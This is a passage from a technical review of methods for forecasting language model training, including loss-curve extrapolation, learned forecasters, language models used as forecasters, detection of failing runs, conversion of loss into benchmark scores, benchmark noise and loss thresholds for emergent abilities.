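NCPL also learned some interactions between settings. Lion, one of the optimizers in the Marin runs, needs much stronger weight decay than AdamW, and NCPL predicted this for a model size it had not been trained on. But for models far larger than those in its training data, it tended to recommend learning rates that were too high, possibly because small models use higher ones. The logs contained no mixture-of-experts models and only two training datasets. Zhang and colleagues had also removed the unstable runs, so NCPL can't predict whether a run will fail.

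### Five epochs of small image classifiers

A much larger collection of runs comes from image recognition. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small classifiers for 15 epochs each, combining three kinds of network with two sets of small images. For each run, they randomly chose the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether to use batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside the network). They used decision trees to predict each run's final accuracy from these settings and the log of its first epochs.

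Forecasts made after five epochs explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy. For the largest network on the harder images, they missed by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 26.9 for always predicting the mean. Forecasts made after one epoch were nearly as accurate, missing by 4.5 points on average.

The log also recorded how consistently the gradients pointed in one direction and how fast the weights grew. Adding these signals to the loss and accuracy curves helped most for that same network, cutting the average error by 2.6 points, and made almost no difference in the easiest case.

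These runs have little in common with language model pretraining. Between 34% and 40% of them failed, so a forecast could explain most of the variation in outcomes by recognizing the bad runs. Five epochs are also a third of the run. Naik and colleagues kept each run's learning rate fixed, so the forecasts didn't have to account for decay. They didn't compare their forecasts with the last-value forecast, and they write that they did not study large language models.

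Their forecasts also carried over poorly to new data. When they applied the trees trained on one set of images to the same network on the other set, the average error rose from 3.8 points to 31.3. The forecasts still ranked the runs better than chance, but the two sets have very different typical accuracies.

### Scoring forecasts on real language model runs

Tea Leaves, the 682-run benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, consists entirely of language model runs: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that 184 individuals and groups had uploaded to Hugging Face. The researchers compared 11 language models as forecasters with curve-fitting methods and predictors trained on past runs.

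One of the pretraining runs, of a single-layer model trained for 1,058 steps, shows how the skill score works. The loss averaged 6.79 nats in the last window before the 20% mark, then fell to 6.20 at 30% of the run and 5.14 at the end. A forecast that repeats 6.79 at all eight scored points has errors that grow from 0.59 to 1.65 and average 1.24. The forecast by Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, had an average error of 0.045. Dividing 0.045 by 1.24 gives 0.036, and subtracting that from 1 gives a skill of 0.96 on this run.

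The benchmark averages such ratios geometrically. Suppose a second run had a ratio of 1.5, because its forecast was worse than the last value. Then

skill = 1 − √(0.036 × 1.5) = 0.77

An ordinary average of the two ratios would give a skill of only 0.23. A few near-perfect forecasts can therefore make up for some bad ones. The score also covers the whole remaining curve, so it can hide a larger error at the end. In this example, Claude Opus 5 forecast a final loss of 4.98 nats. This was too low by 0.16 nats, more than three times its average error on the run.

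### Results by type of run

The table shows the skill of two of the strongest language models and two other forecasters. Its version of NCPL was retrained by Zhao and colleagues on other public runs and also receives the first 20% of the curve. The last column covers the 211 community runs for which every model in a first round of tests gave a valid answer.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Community runs |
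|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| NCPL, retrained | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.17 |

Claude Opus 5's lead over LC-PFN on pretraining is within the margin of error. LC-PFN learned only from artificial curves, so most of what the best language models achieve here seems to need no knowledge of language models. The two methods err on different runs, however. The two language models had 35% to 71% more error than LC-PFN on the quarter of pretraining and fine-tuning runs where LC-PFN did best, and 24% to 47% less on the rest.

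The errors are large in absolute terms. On the 100 pretraining runs from Marin, the average error was 0.15 nats for Claude Opus 5, 0.25 for LC-PFN and 0.53 for the last-value forecast. Many of these runs are short, and their loss is still falling fast at the 20% mark. The models without mixture-of-experts layers have at most 412 million weights. In the earlier Chinchilla example, the last-value forecast was off by about 0.11 nats, so a skill of 0.70 would mean an error of about 0.03. Nobody has shown that the skill stays that high for a model as large as Chinchilla.

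The benchmark doesn't include the shape of the learning-rate schedule for any pretraining or fine-tuning run. It therefore can't show whether language models correctly account for a late decay in the learning rate, which is where knowing a run's settings should help most.

Giving a language model more information sometimes made its forecasts worse. Claude Opus 5's skill on fine-tuning runs fell by 0.19 when it received the settings and description as well as the curve. Most of the fall came from runs that pass over their data several times. In one ten-epoch run, the loss went from 0.625 at the cutoff to 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 forecast 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full information, and it usually mentioned memorization or overfitting when explaining its forecasts for such runs. The extra information reduced the model's error by about a third on pretraining runs where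 warmup filled at least half of the observed part.

Community runs are harder to forecast partly because their logs are sparse. A typical 2% window of a community run holds 7 logged values, compared with 59 in the other test sets. Zhao and colleagues thinned the denser logs to match, added similar noise, and fitted the best smooth curve to each complete run. This reproduced 95% of the gap in how closely a smooth curve fits the two kinds of run. The type of training also matters. On the 140 community runs of fine-tuning and preference training, three of the language models still had a skill of about 0.4, and nearly all the failure was on reward curves.

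### Showing less of the run

Zhao and colleagues also varied how much of each run was observed, using 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs. Every score in this table is relative to the last-value forecast made with 20% of the run observed, so the rows can be compared directly.

| Share of run shown | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LC-PFN | NCPL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.10 | −1.13 | −0.79 |
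| 10% | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The language models' advantage is greatest early on. Given the first tenth of a run, they predict slightly better than LC-PFN does given the first fifth. By the halfway point, LC-PFN has caught up.

When shown none of the loss curve, both language models did worse than the last-value forecast at 20% of the run. But in a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted final losses without seeing any curve, and its predictions put runs from the same source in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.82. The first few percent of a run mainly show the level of the loss, which the settings alone don't give.

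### Test runs that resemble the training runs

A predictor trained on past runs can score well simply because its training data included runs very similar to the test run. Runs from one sweep differ only in a few settings, such as the learning rate or the random seed, and their curves are often nearly the same. The retrained NCPL had a skill of 0.79 on pretraining and fine-tuning together when its training data included other runs from the test run's sweep. Excluding those runs lowered its skill to 0.28. It also lowered the skill of a much simpler method from 0.85 to 0.57. That method finds the five past runs with the most similar beginnings and averages what happened next.

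The figure of 0.28 is probably too low. NCPL's error was 0.46 when Zhao and colleagues removed everything from the test run's source, which should have been harder. But for three of the five groups of test runs, the two versions had trained on the same data and differed only by chance. Averaging the two versions' errors in those groups gives 0.37 without the sweep and 0.39 without the source. Both figures are still less than half of 0.79.

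When testing their predictor, Zhang and colleagues excluded from its training data any runs with the same optimizer, size and token count as the test runs, but kept runs of other sizes from the same project. A developer moving to a new model size in a familiar setup might therefore expect errors like theirs, about 0.02 nats. Developers who have logged many similar sweeps have the most to gain from such a predictor.

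The language models could have had a similar advantage, because their training data may include public logs. To check, Zhao and colleagues collected 129 runs that began after September 26, 2026, too late for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to have seen them. Both models reached a skill of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for LC-PFN, so memory of the logs doesn't seem to explain their results. But these runs came from only six projects, and 85% were pretraining runs, most with smooth curves. Decision trees that saw only the curve did at least as well as the language models, with a skill of 0.76.

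Some information about the future leaked into the community set because Zhao and colleagues worked out each run's schedule from its complete learning-rate log. For 118 of the 232 runs, the first 20% of the log would have given a different schedule. The language models scored poorly on this set anyway, so the leak can't have helped them much, but their real skill there may be even lower.

### Related runs, tools and extra training

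Adding related runs to the prompt helped the most. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 past runs. For each of 125 test runs, they included in the prompt the complete curves of the three past runs with the most similar settings, excluding any from the test run's own sweep. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. Three random runs made almost no difference, and with a database of only 17 runs, the error fell by 10%, which could be chance. But retrieval more than doubled the error on 11% to 16% of the test runs.

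FT-PFN, the small network that forecasts from several curves and their settings at once, used the related runs about as well as a language model did. Given the same three runs, it reached a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on pretraining, and FT-PFN did better on fine-tuning.

Giving the language models tools did little to improve their forecasts. Zhao and colleagues let the models work as agents that could open files, run Python and, in some tests, search papers and code. Claude Opus 5 gained about 0.1 in skill on fine-tuning and at most 0.07 elsewhere, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing. The agents cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. In a smaller test, agents given the related curves forecast no better than models that answered once from the same curves.

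Training a small model on logs worked better. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion weights on 918 runs, which took a little over an hour on one GPU. The model learned to predict each later loss as a ratio to the last observed one, and its skill was 0.69 on pretraining and 0.61 on fine-tuning. About half of the 918 runs were linked to a test run, often only by a broad family name. The model's skill was 0.72 on the 129 later runs, which suggests that these links explain little of the result.

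### Changes that the curve does not show yet

A language model can use a description of something that will happen later in the run, which is information that no curve contains. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 72 runs of 500 steps each, using a model with 124 million weights. In half of the runs, they froze the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, from step 150 onwards. They gave the forecaster only the first 100 steps.

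They asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which of two runs, differing only in this change, would end with the lower loss. Given a description of the change, both models were right on all 36 pairs, whereas picking the run with the lower loss so far did no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol also forecast the size of the effect well, predicting that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098 nats, compared with an actual average of 0.116.

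The 36 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem because they repeat one change across three learning rates, two decay lengths and six random seeds. Assuming that every described change raises the loss would also have given the right answer on all of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained 72 more runs, and in some of these they unfroze embeddings that they had frozen earlier, a change that lowers the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on all 36 new pairs and Claude Opus 5 on 35, while assuming that every change raises the loss was right on only half, so both models had clearly used the direction of the change. But every effect was about 0.1 nats or more, far larger than the differences between random seeds, and the test covers only one kind of change.

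Both models were worse at predicting the effect of the length of the learning-rate decay. The first 72 runs lowered the rate over either the last 20% or the last 60% of training. Among the 33 pairs with a clear difference, Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in 73% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol's numerical forecasts had the longer decay raising the loss by about 0.09 nats, but it lowered the loss by 0.011 nats on average. For this question, a fitted formula such as the Multi-Power Law is probably safer.

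### Choosing which runs to finish

In the replay of ten pretraining sweeps, Zhao and colleagues needed to finish only one run per sweep when GPT-5.6 Sol made the forecasts. To do as well by keeping the runs that were leading at the time, they had to finish a quarter of the runs in the six Marin sweeps and half in the four sweeps from DCLM, another open project. Compared with keeping the leaders, the forecasts saved 33.5% of the training budget in the Marin sweeps and 42.6% in the DCLM sweeps.

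Higher skill did not guarantee a better choice of run. On the Marin sweeps, Claude Opus 5 had a skill of 0.80 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.75, but the single run that Claude Opus 5 would have kept ended, on average, 19% of the sweep's range above the best one. Making the same error on every run in a sweep lowers a forecaster's skill but keeps the runs in the right order, whereas errors that vary from run to run change the order. In a simulation with varying errors, a forecaster needed a skill of about 0.95 before it was safe to finish only one run per sweep.

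The savings also depend on choosing the right forecaster and sweeps. Zhao and colleagues compared using the main language models' forecasts with simply keeping the leading runs. They tested both on all 33 groups of runs, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when a quarter of the runs in each group had finished. The forecasts led to a better choice in 26 comparisons, the same result in 366 and a worse choice in 141. In most groups, the run that led after 20% of training was already good enough.

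### Runs that fail

After five epochs, Naik and colleagues' forecasts gave a failing run a higher risk than a healthy one in at least 99% of pairs. But the researchers counted any run that ended below a set accuracy as a failure, and most of those runs were doing badly from the start. The failures the forecasts missed were mainly runs that looked normal for five epochs and then leveled off just below that accuracy or collapsed.

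Language model developers most need warning of such late failures. Zhao and colleagues took 100 runs that had failed through a lasting jump in loss, invalid numbers, a collapse in reward or a sudden drift away from the starting model during reinforcement learning. They matched each with two healthy runs from the same source. When the observed window ended 2% of the run's length before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave the failing run the higher risk in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When it ended 10% before the failure, Claude Opus 5 did so in 61% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 67%. LC-PFN and NCPL did no better than guessing at any distance from the failure.

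A developer who acts on these warnings also has to limit false alarms. Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs and checked each run at up to four points. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36% of the failures, typically with 9% of the run remaining before the failure. Decision trees based on simple statistics of the curve caught 41% and warned much earlier. A plain threshold on drift from the starting model caught 51%, but 38 of the 100 failures were labeled as failures using that same measure.

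## From loss to benchmark scores

Developers usually forecast a model's task score in two steps. They predict the run's final loss, then use a fitted curve to convert that loss into a score. The conversion can be wrong even when the loss forecast is accurate to within a hundredth of a nat.

### The two-step forecast

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to predict two models' scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. One model had 7 billion weights and trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion weights and trained on about 5 trillion. To make the predictions, they trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion weights, using about 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

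In the first step, they fitted a formula of the Chinchilla form to the small models' task loss on each benchmark. Task loss is the loss on the text of the correct answers, measured in bits per byte so that it depends less on the tokenizer. In the second step, they converted task loss into a score with a logistic curve, which has the shape of an S:

score(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is how far the score can rise above b. At a loss of m, the score has made half of that rise, and k sets how steep the curve is there. The curve was fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints of the small models, after smoothing the values over five checkpoints and discarding the noisy first 10% of each run.

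The forecasts were within 2 points of the real score on four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and off by about 4 points on average across all eight. Predicting scores directly from model size and training tokens, without first predicting task loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points. The forecasts were least accurate on ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenging version. On the easy version, the first step overestimated task loss by 13% for the smaller target model and 16% for the larger one, so the predicted scores were too low.

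For a run already in progress, a developer can replace the first step with any of the loss forecasts in the earlier sections. To account for uncertainty in the conversion, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) refits the curve many times on resampled data and uses the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty in the predicted score.

### How an error in loss becomes an error in score

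Suppose guessing scores 25% on a benchmark, the best possible score is 95%, and the curve has m = 2.1 nats and k = 6. The table shows the effect of a loss forecast that is 0.03 nats too high.

| True final loss (nats) | True score (%) | Error in the forecast score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | 26.9 | −0.3 |
| 2.40 | 34.9 | −1.4 |
| 2.10 | 60.0 | −3.1 |
| 1.80 | 85.1 | −1.6 |
| 1.50 | 93.1 | −0.4 |

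The curve is steepest at m, where its slope is ak/4, or 105 points per nat in this example. A loss error of 0.005 nats there, about the size of the schedule formulas' errors in their original tests, changes the predicted score by half a point. The last-value forecast in the earlier Chinchilla example was off by 0.11 nats, which would change the predicted score by 11 points.

The fitted curve can be wrong too, especially if it is fitted only to early checkpoints. A second benchmark with a best possible score of 75%, m = 2.156 and the same k would have a curve within about half a percentage point of the first between losses of 2.7 and 2.4 nats. At 1.8 nats, though, the first curve gives 85% and the second 70%. A developer whose run has only reached 2.4 nats can't tell from its scores which curve the run is following, even with a perfect forecast of the final loss. Scores from other models that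 have already reached lower losses can show which curve is right, provided that the same curve applies to them.

### Fitting the curve on mid-run checkpoints

In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe FLP, a two-step method they first released in 2024 and named for its path from compute (FLOPs) to loss to performance. They trained 12 small models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters, but on most benchmarks only three scored clearly above chance, which was too few to fit a reliable curve from compute to score.

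FLP gets more data points by using intermediate checkpoints from each run. The first step fits a power law from compute to loss, using only each model's final checkpoint. For the second step, Chen and colleagues saved a checkpoint at every thirtieth of a run and kept those whose training loss had improved. They discarded any that scored less than 5 points above chance, then fitted a straight line from loss to score. They also tried a logistic curve, but its predictions were worse. A straight line is a good approximation to the middle of an S-shaped curve, though it must fail near the top.

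On six benchmarks, the forecasts had relative errors within 5% for models with 7 billion weights and within 10% for models with 13 billion. For a model that scores 60%, a 10% relative error is 6 percentage points.

FLP leaves mid-run checkpoints out of its first step because most of them lack the final learning-rate decay. Including them in the second step does no harm if decay moves a model along the same loss-to-score curve as further training does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that it does. In its plots of 28 models with up to 6 billion weights, the intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend as the final ones, but with more scatter.

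Other results suggest that learning rate decay changes the curve relating loss to benchmark scores. Tian and colleagues' decayed model had a lower loss than their checkpoint average but also lower benchmark scores, so a single curve can't describe both. If decay mainly improves the probabilities of ambiguous words, as Wen and colleagues suggested, then reducing the loss through decay adds fewer correct answers than reducing it by the same amount with more data. A curve fitted before the decay would then overestimate the final score.

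However, the undecayed checkpoints that Qi and colleagues tested fell short mainly in mathematics, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task. A fixed correction to the losses wouldn't remove the bias, because the drop in loss during decay varied from run to run in Ajroldi and colleagues' tests.

Bhagia and colleagues tested their forecast on a 7-billion-parameter model whose training had stopped after 3.9 trillion tokens of a cosine schedule planned for 5 trillion. Before the test, they trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, so that its learning rate had decayed like those of the models they compared it with.

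### Equal losses, different answers

The two-step forecast assumes that models with the same loss get the same score. Du and colleagues tested this with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They scored checkpoints on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. At equal loss, the three models scored almost the same. The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on HellaSwag and TriviaQA. It was weaker on MMLU and GSM8K, where scores stayed at chance level for much of training.

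Du and colleagues also explained why this agreement isn't guaranteed. The probability that a model gives to a correct answer depends on its loss on that answer, while the pretraining loss averages over all tokens in the training text. Suppose 1% of tokens are the results of calculations, and two models both have an average loss of 2.00 nats. The first has a loss of 1 nat on the calculation results. The second has a loss of 3 nats on them but is 0.02 nats better on the other tokens. The first model then gives the correct result a typical probability of 37%, compared with 5% for the second.

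Differences like this are most likely when the training data change. Chen and colleagues trained models on mixtures of general text and code, with code making up as much as half. More code can lower the loss on code and raise it on other text, leaving the average unchanged. They therefore built a second version of FLP, which predicts the loss separately for five kinds of text and converts the five losses into a score with a very small neural network. Its errors were within 10% on most benchmarks but reached 20% to 30% on TriviaQA. On a fixed mixture, using separate losses made forecasts worse, because the five losses fell together and each added its own forecast error.

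Bhagia and colleagues used the task loss, which avoids averaging over irrelevant text. But a model can raise the probability of both the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, so its task loss can improve without changing which answer it chooses.

### Tasks with other shapes

Many tasks don't follow a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and finds that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

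The share would differ under other test conditions. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, had an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared when the range was wider. The later part of a training run also covers a narrow range of losses, so a task can look trendless there even if it improves steadily over a wider range.

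The validation text used to measure the loss can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they used code instead, the C4 models appeared far better at any given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, switching the validation text reversed which collection seemed better.

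Architecture seems to matter much less than data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compares more than 6,000 checkpoints and finds that the relation between training loss and test loss depends mainly on the pretraining data. Transformers and Mamba, a different architecture, behaved almost identically when trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this pattern to compare architectures by loss. They assume that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if their losses are equal, even on tasks whose scores nobody can forecast.

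A developer can therefore more safely use a conversion curve from smaller models trained on the same data than one from a published model of the right size trained on different data. If the data mixture changes partway through the run, a curve fitted before the change may no longer apply.

### Forecasting from past scores

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted formula with NeuNeu, a small neural network with 19.5 million weights. NeuNeu is trained on data from other runs to learn how benchmark scores change during training.

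The network receives the run's past scores on one task and the amount of compute between them. For example, a developer might enter a score of 50%, a gap of one unit, a score of 60%, and a gap of five units to get a predicted score for five units after the 60% checkpoint. Because the gaps are relative, the same network can handle small and large runs. It also receives the individual probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, rather than their average.

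Four convolutional layers, which repeatedly combine neighboring values, compress these probabilities into a single vector. A six-layer transformer then takes this vector, the scores and the gaps as input. It outputs the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% points of its predicted distribution for the future score. Each point has a different training penalty. For the 90% point, the penalty for an estimate that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, so the network learns to place this point where about 90% of real scores fall below it. The 50% point is the forecast.

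Hu and colleagues trained the network on score curves from 144 public runs in DataDecide, a collection built to compare pretraining data. The runs combined six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion weights, with 24 datasets, and each run had curves for 66 tasks, giving 9,504 curves in total. During training, they randomly removed 40% of the scores, so the network also learned to handle missing scores.

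Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on runs with new random seeds, a dataset absent from its training data, and other model families, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and a hybrid model that isn't a pure transformer. NeuNeu used the scores from the first 20% of each run to predict the rest. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss instead of a forecast.

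The table shows the average errors on five benchmarks, in percentage points. The "past scores only" column gives the errors for a version of NeuNeu without the token probabilities. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | Logistic curve | LC-PFN | Past scores only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
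| MMLU | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

About 90% of the improvement over the logistic curves came from replacing them with a network that takes past scores as input, and adding token probabilities accounted for the rest. A version given the average probability instead did no better than one given past scores alone. This suggests that the individual token probabilities contain information that the average loses, but using it improves predictions by only a fraction of a point on most tasks.

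Part of that 90% probably arises because the logistic curve used no scores from the run being forecast. Hu and colleagues fitted one curve per task to all the training runs. On ARC-Easy, the curve overestimated the scores of a model with 150 million weights and underestimated those of a model with 1 billion. Shifting it to pass through each run's early scores might have corrected much of this error. The comparison also lacks the last-value forecast, which would show how much of NeuNeu's accuracy comes from having the run's current score as input.

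The logistic curves had about four times as much error on Pythia and the hybrid model as on runs with new seeds. These models differ from the training runs in data as well as size and architecture, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that data matter most. NeuNeu did better than the curves on these models, and also on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training.

NeuNeu's predicted ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, contained 77.6% of actual scores, close to the intended 80%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves and 50% for guessing.

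Like the methods that only extend a loss curve, NeuNeu receives no information about the learning-rate schedule, so it can't account for a decay that hasn't begun. The tests also covered only multiple-choice tasks, and scores on tasks such as writing programs may develop differently.

### Scores that change between checkpoints

A benchmark score fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next even without any real change in ability. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion weights, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores kept rising and falling throughout training in all nine task categories except translation. Bigger models' scores weren't consistently steadier.

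Over the last 20% of checkpoints, the largest model's overall score averaged 47.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation was higher in some categories, at 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions and 2.5 for linking names to encyclopedia entries, but it was only 0.5 for mathematics. These figures include any real progress during that period, so they slightly overstate the noise.

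The scores moved because the model kept switching between right and wrong answers on many individual questions from checkpoint to checkpoint. If these flips were independent, they would mostly cancel. On a test of 1,000 questions with 100 that flip at random, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A much larger value means that the test is smaller, more answers flip, or answers flip together.

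Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured the same effect on 30 English benchmarks. For models with 1 billion weights, scores on the challenging version of ARC spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. They argue that this noise limits how accurate any forecast can be, because nobody can predict which way the score will move at the last checkpoint. Across the 30 benchmarks, scaling-law forecasts tended to have larger errors when the target model's scores were noisier, with a correlation of 0.65.

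### Getting steadier scores

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of several checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues tested whether training datasets rank in the same order on small models as on larger ones. Averaging raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% on the mean of all 30 benchmarks. They also found that, at almost every point in a training run, a moving average of the scores predicted the final order better than a single checkpoint did.

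Averaging the weights instead also helps, but not always by much. Nishida and colleagues used it to reduce the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 to 0.4 points. For several window lengths, the standard deviation of the multiple-choice score was still more than 2 points.

A developer can also choose better questions. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by how widely scores varied between models relative to the noise in those scores. The top 16 subjects alone ordered pairs of models correctly 2.6 percentage points more often than the full test. Many of the lowest-ranked subjects contain a lot of mislabeled questions.

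*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* goes further and picks the questions separately for every checkpoint. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the results of 102 earlier models to estimate how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − h)))

where θ is the model's ability, h is the question's difficulty and d is how sharply it separates models. A question gives information about θ in proportion to d²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The program therefore asks the most informative question, updates its estimate of θ and repeats, so an early checkpoint gets easy questions and a late one gets hard questions.

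They tested this on six benchmarks and six models with 61 to 94 checkpoints each. To measure noise, they added up the sizes of a score's changes between checkpoints and divided the total by its net change over the run. A steady rise would give about 1. The table compares this ratio for random questions scored by accuracy and chosen questions scored by estimated ability.

| Questions per benchmark | Random questions | Chosen questions |
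|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

A hundred chosen questions gave a steadier curve than 500 random ones. With 500 questions, the rank correlation between a checkpoint's position in the run and its score also rose from 0.79 to 0.88. Most of the noise reduction came from choosing the questions, since estimating ability from random questions left the ratio at 17.8 for 100 questions and 10.9 for 500. The method needs results from comparable models, and it can't separate a new model from others if no earlier model could answer any of the remaining questions.

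Another option is to measure a model's loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, instead of counting how many problems it solves. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread in results across different models by the variation in one model's results near the end of training. Switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. On MBPP, small models' results also put pairs of datasets in the same order as larger models' results 95.3% of the time, up from 68.3%. But these tests used bits per byte for the large models too, so they show that this loss is easier to predict, not that it predicts how many problems a model will solve. A developer who needs that number must still convert the loss into it.

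### The smallest change a forecast can detect

If a single checkpoint's score has a standard deviation of s and the noise is independent between checkpoints, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.41s. The difference must therefore exceed about 2.8s before it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the figures from Nishida and colleagues, this threshold is 1.7 points for the overall score and about 8 points for the multiple-choice category. Averaging five independent scores on each side of the comparison would reduce the thresholds to 0.8 and 3.6 points, but neighboring checkpoints share some of their noise, so the actual reduction is smaller.

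The noise also limits how accurate a forecast can appear. If the noise is normally distributed, a perfect forecast of the underlying score would still miss a single checkpoint's measured score by 0.8 standard deviations on average, which is 0.5 points overall and 2.3 points for multiple choice. NeuNeu's average error of 1.99 points comes from other models and tasks, so it isn't directly comparable, but an error of that size may leave little room for improvement on a noisy benchmark.

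Noise hides more progress where the conversion curve is flatter. After a fifth of Chinchilla's training, the loss still has 0.11 nats to fall. At the midpoint of the example curve with a slope of 105 points per nat there, that drop would raise the score by about 11 points, far above a threshold of 1.7. Near the top of the same curve, the same drop, from 1.61 to 1.50 nats, raises the score by just under 1.7 points. A developer comparing two single checkpoints there could not tell whether the last four fifths of training had improved the score.

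## Abilities that have not appeared yet

Suppose a developer is 20% of the way through a run, and every checkpoint so far has scored about 25% on a test with four choices per question. These scores don't indicate whether accuracy will stay at chance until the end of the run or start to rise next week. The developer can't fit a logistic conversion curve to them, and the past scores that NeuNeu relies on show no trend.

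*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores alone is not enough to predict such an ability. The same problem arises when extrapolating from early checkpoints within a single run.

### A loss at which scores leave chance

Du and colleagues compared benchmark scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight of their 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models of all three sizes scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then improved gradually.

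The four benchmarks differ in language and in the form of their answers, so a shared threshold is surprising. Du and colleagues suspect that the cause is the benchmarks' difficulty. RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but each question comes with an article to read, and RACE scores rose from the start.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" defines an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Scores on a test of such an ability stay at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, then rise as the loss falls further.

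### From a loss forecast to a date

With a known threshold, a loss forecast also predicts when the ability will appear. If the loss follows L₀ + A × t^(−a), it reaches η after

t = [A / (η − L₀)]^(1/a)

tokens. The table applies this to the two fits from the earlier example of a 100-billion-token run, which nearly coincide over the first 20 billion tokens.

| Threshold (nats) | Crossing on the first curve (billion tokens) | Crossing on the second curve (billion tokens) |
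|---|---|---|
| 2.35 | 35 | 40 |
| 2.25 | 69 | 94 |
| 2.15 | 159 | 363 |

The forecast of when an ability will appear is much less certain than the forecast loss because the loss curve is so flat. On the first curve, an error of 0.01 nats in the threshold moves a crossing at 69 billion tokens by about 5 billion tokens. If the threshold is 2.15 nats, both curves imply that the ability won't appear within the planned run, but they give very different estimates of how much longer it would take.

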